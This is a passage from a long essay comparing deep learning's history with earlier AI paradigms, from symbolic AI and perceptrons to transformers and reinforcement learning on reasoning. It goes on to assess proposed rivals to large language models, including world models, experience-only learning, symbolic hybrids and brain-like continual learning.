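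Deep learning differs most from the Higgs mechanism in what researchers know about possible rivals. Particle physicists knew what any alternative would have to do and at what energy its effects would have to appear. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a learning system must contain to be generally intelligent. When they say that they cannot think of another way to reach AGI, their position is closer to that of Weismann, who could not think of another way for cells to become different. The physicists had also put decades of work into the alternatives before the collider tested them, whereas most of the money in AI goes to improving one family of methods. In this respect the rivals to deep learning resemble the turbojet around 1930, when experts compared a highly developed engine with one that hardly anybody had tried to build.

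## Earlier AI paradigms and the rivals they dismissed

Symbolic AI led the field from the late 1950s until the 1980s, and its supporters argued for it much as people now argue for deep learning. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon proposed that intelligence requires a kind of machine they called a physical symbol system.

Such a machine stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. A symbol is a physical pattern that gives the machine access to something else, such as an object or a process it can carry out. In a chess program, for example, one expression stands for the position on the board, and a process turns it into the expression for the position after a move. The program chooses a move by heuristic search, which means generating possible continuations and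 using knowledge of chess to decide which are worth following.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "general intelligent action" for intelligence as broad as a person's, which is close to AGI. "Sufficient" meant that people could organize any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" meant that anything generally intelligent, including a human, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

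Their evidence for sufficiency was a growing number of working programs. The first chess programs could do little more than play legally, but ten or fifteen years later, programs could compete with serious amateurs. Researchers had also begun to work on language, vision and speech. Newell and Simon wrote that any limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent", and they attributed the slow pace of progress mainly to a shortage of resources. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Finally, they offered what they called negative evidence, "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how a person or a machine could act intelligently.

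Newell and Simon considered two possible competitors, both from psychology. Behaviorists explained behavior by associations between stimuli and responses, while Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organized wholes that cannot be understood piece by piece. Newell and Simon objected that neither school had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behavior in complex tasks, or stated its theory as precisely as a computer program. They added that both theories were vague enough to be reinterpreted as information processing and absorbed into the symbol system hypothesis. A new rival could hardly succeed by these standards, because a vague theory would count as a version of their own, and a precise one would need to have already shown that it could produce intelligent behavior.

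Some limits were apparent by then. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had warned the British government about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a search must consider. If each chess position allows 30 moves, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. Newell and Simon discussed this problem at length and hoped to control it with better knowledge. They also acknowledged that programs were far worse than people at seeing and hearing. They thought this was partly because the human eye and ear have special circuits that process many signals at once. Neural network researchers thought the whole brain worked in roughly that way.

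### The rival that Newell and Simon left out

Eighteen years earlier, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) had described a competing approach. In a simple perceptron, a grid of light sensors sends signals through random connections to a layer of association units. Each association unit fires if its incoming signals add up to more than a threshold. The units that fire send signals to response units, which indicate what the machine has recognized. The machine learns by changing the strength of the association units' signals. Its memory of a shape is spread over many units, so it has no stored symbol for "square" or rule for recognizing one.

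This was a specific hypothesis. Rosenblatt derived equations that used six measurable quantities, such as the number of units and connections, to predict how well a perceptron would learn, and he tested the theory in computer simulations. The perceptron did fail Newell and Simon's other test, since nobody had shown that it could act intelligently in complex tasks. But symbol systems had not passed an equally demanding test, because by Newell and Simon's own account, few of their programs had reached expert level at anything.

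Newell and Simon must have known about neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes Newell recalling that until the early 1960s, researchers from all the competing camps knew each other's work and went to the same conferences. Olazaran suggests that Newell and Simon could claim in 1976 to have no serious competitor because most of the field believed that the perceptron had failed. If so, the perceptron was a neglected alternative rather than an unconceived one.

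### What the perceptron could not do

Rosenblatt already knew that the perceptron had serious limits. It could learn to name the color of an object on the left, but it had great difficulty with relationships between objects, such as naming the object to the left of a square. He concluded that handling such relationships would need a system "more advanced in principle".

A much simpler task shows why one layer of adjustable connections is too weak. Exclusive-or should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit gives 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and θ is the threshold. It must give 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must give 1 when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is then also greater than θ. The unit therefore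 gives 1 when both inputs are 1, so no choice of weights and threshold can compute exclusive-or.

Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. The hidden unit, h, comes on only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit comes on when x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit cancels them and the output stays off. Olazaran found that researchers understood this by 1961. In a review published that year, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. Researchers still lacked a general rule for training the hidden units.

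In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved much stronger results about what single-layer machines cannot do. One concerns whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, when each association unit receives input from only a small region. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end made it connected, but changing both left it in two pieces, so the problem was exclusive-or on a larger scale. No unit received input from both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total score added up. If each change alone raised the score enough for the perceptron to classify the figure as connected, both together must have raised it further, and the perceptron would give the wrong answer.

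Minsky and Papert also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, mostly with disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones, and making them bigger or running them longer seldom helped much. This was a negative forecast about scaling. It was reasonable for the machines people had tested, but the results provided little evidence about networks whose hidden units could also learn.

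Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about those networks, and they called checking that judgement an important problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems too harsh, because they labeled it as a guess and mentioned that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem. The bigger mistake was to treat the guess like one of the book's theorems. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, later wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". But he conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer machines were the heart of the approach. He also admitted to some hostility, partly because he thought neural networks were wasting research money.

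Minsky and Papert's book did not cause the decline by itself. Olazaran found that neural network research was in crisis by about 1965, although Minsky's objections were already circulating. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could not train multilayer networks well and moved on to antennas and signal filters, where its learning rule was very useful. A group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic robotics when its funding for neural networks ended in 1966. Rosenblatt continued with little money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically gave projects $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or millions and had chosen symbolic AI. When the book appeared, few people were still in a position to answer it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block did reply in 1970 that the potential of more complex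 perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Rosenblatt died in 1971.

Olazaran concludes that social processes settled the controversy, and that the critics' case was not intrinsically superior. This is convincing for multilayer networks, where neither side had much evidence, but less so for single-layer perceptrons, because the theorems about them were correct regardless of funding.

### Backpropagation

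The missing training rule was backpropagation, which calculates how every weight in a multilayer network affects the error. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference to the output and gave no hint about which way to adjust it. If the output of each unit instead changes smoothly with its input, the effect of a small change can be traced through the whole network. The error signal for a hidden unit j is

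δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σ wⱼₖδₖ,

where zⱼ is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of its response, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and δₖ is that unit's error signal. The sum runs over all the units k that it feeds. A hidden unit therefore receives more of the blame if it has a strong influence on units that contributed to the error. The calculation starts at the output and works backward, and a single pass gives the information needed to adjust every weight by gradient descent.

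Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963, and several people reinvented it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. So most neural network researchers in 1969 did not know about an essential part of their own approach. When a neglected alternative depends on a component that researchers haven't conceived of, they can easily mistake the missing part for a fatal flaw.

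Even after 1986, the results of backpropagation were easy to dismiss. Papert thought people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new methods, and pointed out that a small network had needed 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive-or, which has only four possible inputs. He was right that this was a slow way to learn a trivial function, but backpropagation could also train networks with millions of weights on tasks for which nobody could write a good program. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used it to train a network that read handwritten digits.

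### Waiting for hardware

Neural networks still took more than two decades to become the leading approach. Hooker attributes much of the delay to what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications can run at once. The standard processors of the 1980s executed instructions one after another and moved data to and from memory through a narrow channel. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules but were awkward for networks. Several specialized AI computers of the period were also better suited to logic, and companies could not afford to keep developing chips for neural networks without a large market.

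Video games eventually provided that market. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel, had become cheap and powerful by the 2000s, and researchers began to train networks on them. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in a 2012 experiment to train a network to recognize cats, and that a year later another experiment did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

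The breakthrough came in 2012 in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and made an error when the correct category was not among their five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network on 1.2 million images, using two GPUs for five or six days. Its error rate was 15.3%, while the next best entry had 26.2%. Most of the other competitors applied a learning algorithm to features that people had designed by hand. Within about two years nearly all the leading entries were deep networks, and by 2015 the best error rate was 3.6%.

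Deep learning succeeded partly through luck with GPUs, but it also needed far more computation of any kind than earlier researchers had. Training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, would have needed about a century to do this at its peak speed of about 160 million operations a second. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the perceptron controversy* similarly argues that specialized neural hardware would have required an unaffordable amount of silicon. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s even if there had been money for one.

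Even if Newell and Simon had taken neural networks seriously in 1976, they could not have built a modern one. Their decision to work on symbolic AI was defensible, but they had no good reason to treat the lack of a successful competitor as evidence that intelligence required symbol systems, because nobody could yet test the main alternative properly.

The hardware problem can recur in a way that favors the current paradigm. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that are already successful. Her example is capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips that most deep learning uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect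 other ways of generating text. But researchers can influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which would help create a market for it.

### What became of symbolic AI

Symbolic AI had its greatest commercial success in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to tasks such as configuring computers. These systems were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. By the time of the ImageNet result, methods that learned statistical patterns from data had already replaced hand-written rules in much of AI, so deep learning did not directly replace the paradigm Newell and Simon had defended.

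Deep learning has not strictly refuted Newell and Simon's hypothesis either. LLMs run on digital computers, which Newell and Simon considered close relatives of physical symbol systems, and the text they process consists of symbols, so a determined defender could count them as a success for the hypothesis. But this would do little to vindicate someone who had concluded in 1976 that the way to build general intelligence was to write symbolic structures by hand and search through them. If the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence is broad enough to fit any result, it gives researchers little guidance about what to build.

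Some deep learning systems also used methods from the old paradigm. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used deep networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, but it also searched through possible continuations, as chess programs had done for decades.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The shifts within deep learning have been much faster. Until 2017 the leading systems for translation were recurrent networks, whose running memory at each step depends on the previous memory and the next token:

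hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

A recurrent network cannot calculate its memory at token 1,000 until it has processed the 999 tokens before it, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work unused. A transformer passes information between tokens through attention, which requires up to a million comparisons in each layer for a passage of 1,000 tokens, but the GPU can do them in parallel during training. The transformer therefore trains faster, even though it does more arithmetic on long passages.

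"Attention Is All You Need," the Google paper that introduced the transformer in June 2017, reported better translations than the best earlier systems with a fraction of the computation for training. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both transformers, followed in 2018. By 2020 transformers dominated language research and were beginning to compete in image recognition. That year Google Translate used a transformer to read the original sentence but still used a recurrent network to write the translation, partly because the recurrent network produced text faster.

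Nobody had conceived of the complete transformer much before 2017, but most of its parts were familiar. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014, and the transformer removed the recurrence and relied on attention. Researchers kept backpropagation, gradient descent, GPUs, and most of their software and data, so those who worked on recurrent networks could easily switch to transformers without learning a new field.

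### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The next major shift came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers had already used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train models such as ChatGPT, but they now began to use much more reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult high school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

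DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a method of this kind in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt then receives a score,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts. Suppose that 4 out of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct attempts score about 1.73 and the incorrect ones about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the incorrect attempts less likely.

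If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost never get a useful signal from a group of 16. This helps to explain why reinforcement learning on reasoning, another known idea, had to wait for something it lacked, in this case strong pretrained models. Ronald Williams had already published a general algorithm of this type in 1992. In 2016 OpenAI launched Universe, a project that used reinforcement learning to train agents to play games and use websites, but the agents had no pretrained knowledge of language and made little progress.

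Reasoning models spread to all the leading developers in less than a year. Google released one in December 2024 and Anthropic in February 2025. These models kept the transformer and pretraining but added a much longer final stage of training.

| Shift | Earlier form of the idea | Convincing result | Time from that result to wide adoption | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image features to deep networks | Perceptron, 1958; trained digit reader, 1989 | ImageNet, 2012 | About 2 years | The labeled data and the tests, but few of the features |
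| Recurrent networks to transformers | Attention, 2014 | Translation, 2017 | About 3 years | Nearly all the training methods and hardware |
| Mainly pretraining to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning | General algorithm, 1992 | o1, 2024 | Less than 1 year | Nearly everything |

The dates of adoption are approximate, but in each case researchers changed their methods quickly once they had a convincing result. The time between the first idea and that result varied far more. Only the shift to deep networks replaced a dominant method across the whole field. For claims about deep learning, the other two shifts were successes of the existing paradigm. They are still relevant to claims about LLMs, because they show how much can change while the basic method of learning stays the same.

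### Known ideas, wrongly judged

In these cases, people who saw no serious rival to their own approach usually knew of the one that later succeeded, at least in outline. They misjudged it because the version they considered lacked a training rule, enough computation or a good starting model. These cases are therefore more like that of the turbojet than like the unconceived theories in Stanford's main argument.

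The distinction also affects the probability model of the failed search, which counts only whether researchers report a serious rival. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that having no rivals and having three are equally likely. Researchers have a 0.5 chance of coming across each rival but recognize only one in five of those as serious. Their chance of reporting any given rival is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as in a hard search. If they report none, the probability that the current paradigm will reach AGI first rises from 0.625 to 0.684. It would rise to 0.917 if they recognized every rival they came across. A field that is bad at judging rivals can therefore explore many ideas and still provide only weak evidence that its paradigm has no rival.

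People on both sides have made this mistake. In 1958 Rosenblatt argued that refining the brain models based on symbolic logic could never account for biological intelligence. Minsky and Papert expected multilayer networks to be sterile. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Marcus (2003) called these networks the only explicitly formulated competitors to symbol manipulation, but argued that they did not offer an adequate basis for cognition. His claim was about how the human mind works, so the success of LLMs does not settle it. But anyone who concluded from such arguments that networks of this family could not become good at language or mathematics was wrong. Critics of deep learning today should be equally careful about treating a weakness of current models as a permanent limit.

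Dismissed ideas that later succeeded are a small and biased sample, because people write histories of them and forget most of the ideas that deserved dismissal. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent the decade after 1982 developing parallel computers for logic programming, but it did not lead to the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for. People who doubted that approach were probably right. The history of AI therefore gives no reason to think that a typical neglected method will succeed.

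The direct evidence for the sufficiency claim is also much better for deep learning today than it was for Newell and Simon's approach. They had separate programs for chess, theorem proving and other narrow tasks, while a single LLM can now do many kinds of work that nobody specifically programmed it to do. The argument from the absence of rivals has not improved as much, because a poor result from an undeveloped rival is still hard to interpret. In 1969, a poor result from a multilayer perceptron could have meant that the idea was wrong, that nobody knew how to train the network, or that the computer was too small.

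## Proposed rivals to large language models, and the evidence about what these models lack

Several prominent researchers have left large AI companies to build something other than an LLM. They all think LLMs lack something essential, but they disagree about what it is. Their prototypes are far weaker than the leading LLMs at almost everything. This is only weak evidence against the ideas behind them, since the multilayer perceptron also looked unpromising in 1969 and later became the basis of deep learning. Their claims about what LLMs lack are easier to test than their proposed alternatives, because LLMs already exist.

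### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and then launched the company AMI Labs. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for an April lecture, he asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. He thinks AI needs a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action.

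A world model can be trained to predict future video pixel by pixel, but much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the reason methods that generate raw data work well for language but poorly for sensor data. LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the next image's numbers from the current ones and the planned action. Training compares the predicted numbers with the encoder's numbers for the next image, rather than comparing pixels, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details.

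To make a robot act, an operator supplies a picture of the desired result. The system then searches for the sequence of actions a that minimizes

‖ẑ(a) − g‖,

where ẑ(a) is the predicted final state and g is the encoded picture of the goal. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

An encoder can make prediction easy by discarding information that planning requires. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a model trained on videos of real robots in many different rooms. The encoder kept the background, which is easy to predict because it hardly changes, but lost track of the robot's arm. Plans made with this model were useless. The researchers fixed the problem by also training the model to infer the action between two successive states.

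Long tasks are also difficult because a robot may first have to move away from its goal, as when it reaches away from a shelf to get the cup it will put there. A planner that tries to get closer to the goal at every step will get stuck. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues describe a system with two world models, in which a slower one plans in large steps and gives the faster one an intermediate target. In 50 trials with a single level of planning, a real robot arm never picked up a cup and put it in the right place. With two levels, it succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with a box. The best competing systems, which adapt LLM-style networks to control robots, succeeded in 68% with the cup and 36% with the box, and had about 77 times as much training data. They received written instructions instead of a picture, so the comparison is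 only approximate. In a simulated maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, although a fourth lowered it to 63%. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method with a physical robot that replans as it moves.

JEPA models also seem to benefit from scale. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Their prediction error followed the curve

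L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the computation used for training and E is the error that no amount of computation would remove. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two largest models well. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but none could push an object toward a target until about 10²². On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them correctly in 27%.

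Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models are already close to the error floor E with their present data and training method. That floor fell when they trained the models to predict further ahead. Their robot used only one level of planning. This may be why a system with less data but two levels of planning did better at picking up and placing objects, although the two teams used different setups.

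These results are good for robots but very far from general intelligence. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that JEPA also has a practical disadvantage, because its predictions are lists of numbers that people and ordinary software cannot read. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, by mid-November 2026 AMI Labs had announced no models or benchmark results and did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and LLMs "complementary", so the company may not be trying to replace LLMs.

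It is also unclear how far LLMs lack world models. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model's internal activity still represented the position of the pieces. In a later experiment, a transformer predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map researchers reconstructed from it contained impossible streets. A model trained on text or symbols can evidently learn a world model, but it can also predict well with an inaccurate one.

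### Learning from experience without human data

David Silver led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 until he left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5 billion by September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitating people. Today's LLMs get most of their knowledge from human text and use reinforcement learning to apply it better. Silver wants reinforcement learning to produce the knowledge itself, because a system that learns from people may have trouble getting far beyond them.

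The best result for this approach is still AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. It beat the strongest specialized programs, including the chess engine Stockfish.

Board games suit this method unusually well because a program can simulate them perfectly with very little computation, and there is no doubt about who won. Neither is true of running a business or developing a theory. The poor results of OpenAI's Universe project show how little trial and error achieves when useful rewards are rare. Silver's company plans to train its agents in a specially built simulated world, so its success depends heavily on how much of the real world the simulation can include.

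Richard Sutton, who taught Silver, doubts that any simulation will be good enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be rough and must keep changing as the agent's circumstances change. They therefore want agents to learn continually from real experience, and they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, Silver's superlearner could master its simulation and still be unprepared for the real world. Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but nobody has a way to measure that.

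### Hybrids of networks and symbols

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from explicit symbols. In 2022 he described three ways in which scaling might fail: there might be too little data, there might be too little computing power, or some important tasks might not improve with scale. He wrote that any one of these problems would make a new paradigm necessary. As an example of the third, he cited a test of implied meaning. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the implied answer is no. The best model of the time got 80.6% of such questions right, and larger models were often hardly better than smaller ones. None of the three problems had stopped LLMs from improving by the end of 2026, though one of them still could.

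Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, runs Unreasonable Labs, which combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning. He compares an LLM to a very dense net. More data and parameters make the net denser but still leave holes, where he thinks truly new ideas lie. He thinks people get new ideas by continually revising a graph of connected concepts, and that an LLM with fixed weights cannot do this. His company wants to give an LLM a graph like this.

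The company's best-known demonstration does little to support the theory. An engineer asked the system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed layers of scales like those on a butterfly's wing. When journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design. Scientists had published papers on such structures for decades, so both systems could have relied on known ideas.

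*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a symbolic program with no neural network. AlexNot attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few colored grids shown before and after a change. It searches for the shortest program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, using built-in pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either system alone. Case and Danger say that AI should not return to purely symbolic methods. Their result suggests that symbolic search can cheaply solve some problems that networks miss, at least where someone can supply suitable detectors.

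LLMs already use part of this rival approach. They routinely write programs, run them and use the results, and some write proofs that a separate program checks line by line. If hybrids do lead to AGI, the first AGI may well be an LLM with better tools.

### Byrnes's brain-like learning

Steven Byrnes has no prototype, and his evidence is the human brain. His objection to LLMs is that a system cannot acquire the ability to learn continually through imitation learning. Pretraining is imitation learning because the model learns to write what a person would have written next. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean what happens to someone over twenty years in a profession, as new ideas change the brain and make further ideas possible.

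Byrnes asks us to imagine a network that starts with random weights and learns the video game Breakout over a million updates. A transformer watches throughout and learns to predict the network's moves. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may be able to play as the network did when it was a beginner or an expert. But to improve as the network did, it would have to work out what a million changes to the network's weights would have produced, without changing its own. Byrnes accepts that a transformer with frozen weights can imitate a few steps of learning, but he thinks it can't imitate millions of steps that build on one another.

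The same should hold for ideas. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from an LLM's training text and later put several textbooks on the subject into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the subject or answer hard questions that the books don't cover. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it produces its next token and starts again with the same weights.

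Critics reply that the model can write down what it has worked out and start from its notes. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to reward it for writing notes that it finds helpful later. Byrnes answers that reading these notes would be like reading more of a textbook. By this argument, if a person spent months learning algebra and sent her notes back to her earlier self, they would not save her much time. Both positions are plausible, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

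This argument is narrower than Byrnes's overall view and applies only to models with frozen weights. He allows that developers might find a way to keep training an LLM on its own experience, in which case the continual learning would come from the training procedure. Critics add that AGI may need less continual learning than he supposes, because a model that has already learned most of what people have written has less left to learn.

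### How far each rival departs from the current paradigm

| Proposal | Is it an LLM? | Is it deep learning? | Does it learn from data or experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | No | Yes, RoboJEPA is a transformer | Yes |
| Learning only from experience | No | Yes | Yes |
| LLM with a graph of concepts | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AlexNot | No | No | Yes, with built-in detectors |
| Brain-like learning | No | Unclear | Yes |

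If LeCun or Silver succeeds, the first-arrival claim could be false for LLMs, but deep learning would have succeeded again, as it would with Sutton's program. Brain-like learning is harder to classify because Byrnes expects someone to write it as an ordinary program that updates weights, possibly by gradient descent. Only AlexNot clearly avoids neural networks, and its creators don't propose it as a replacement.

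### Can AI learn from little experience?

A journalist writing in Transformer needed 50 supervised hours of driving before the test for a Florida license. At 30 miles per hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. These figures exaggerate the difference in how much practice each needs, since Waymo's system did not need all those miles to become competent, and a teenager has had many years of practice at seeing and moving. But the difference is still very large. Waymo's system uses deep learning but is not an LLM, so the need for far more practice than people is not specific to models that learn from text.

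The rivals have not clearly solved the problem of learning from limited experience either. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that a world model could plan a robot's movements after training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, but the model had already learned from internet-scale video. LLMs likewise can learn tasks from a few examples only after an enormous amount of pretraining. But GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs cannot learn anything new from limited experience.

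Physical skill is a better case for LeCun, although LLMs are improving there too. FutureSearch reports that a version of Google's Gemini 4 scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about the physical world, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, which tests robot control in simulation. Neither score means that a robot can clear a table in a house it has never seen. If AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks, slow learning of physical skills may not matter much, unless the same weakness affects how a model learns an unfamiliar job.

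### Can LLMs keep learning after release?

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that businesses outside programming were getting little value from LLMs because the models lacked necessary abilities. AI companies often blame slow adoption on the time that businesses need to adjust to any new technology. Patel called this explanation "cope" and cited Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who are also new to the economy but start being useful almost immediately.

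Research in 2026 has narrowed the gap somewhat. One model, described earlier, improved by editing its own weights. In February, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of extra weights for an LLM. The LLM can then use the document's contents without having the document in its context window. This normally takes many steps of gradient descent.

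Byrnes would not count this as continual learning, because the system stores knowledge that people already worked out and wrote down. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B, the methods that kept old skills better were slow to replace outdated facts. LLMs can now absorb documents and make modest improvements after release, but none of these experiments followed a model for months while it became an expert in a new job. Continual learning is therefore still the best-supported of the claimed gaps.

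### Can LLMs produce something new?

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, followed the next day. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.

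Earlier that month, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a version in Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

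These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. Experts had looked for them for decades without finding them, so the models could not have copied them. If Cao's net has holes, they did not contain at least some of the ideas that mathematicians most wanted.

Byrnes's claim is harder to test with results like these. Other people had posed both problems and defined the concepts needed to state them. A model that can solve such problems may still be unable to invent a subject like linear algebra. Mathematics also gives developers an unusually clear signal for reinforcement learning, because a proof is either valid or not, while feedback on a business strategy is rarely so definite. But very few human researchers have founded a new field, so an AI could match people at most cognitive tasks without founding one. This gap is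 therefore more relevant to superintelligence than to AGI.

### Are LLMs reliable?

A system can prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes that a child would not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, but they averaged only 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and do not show its worst.

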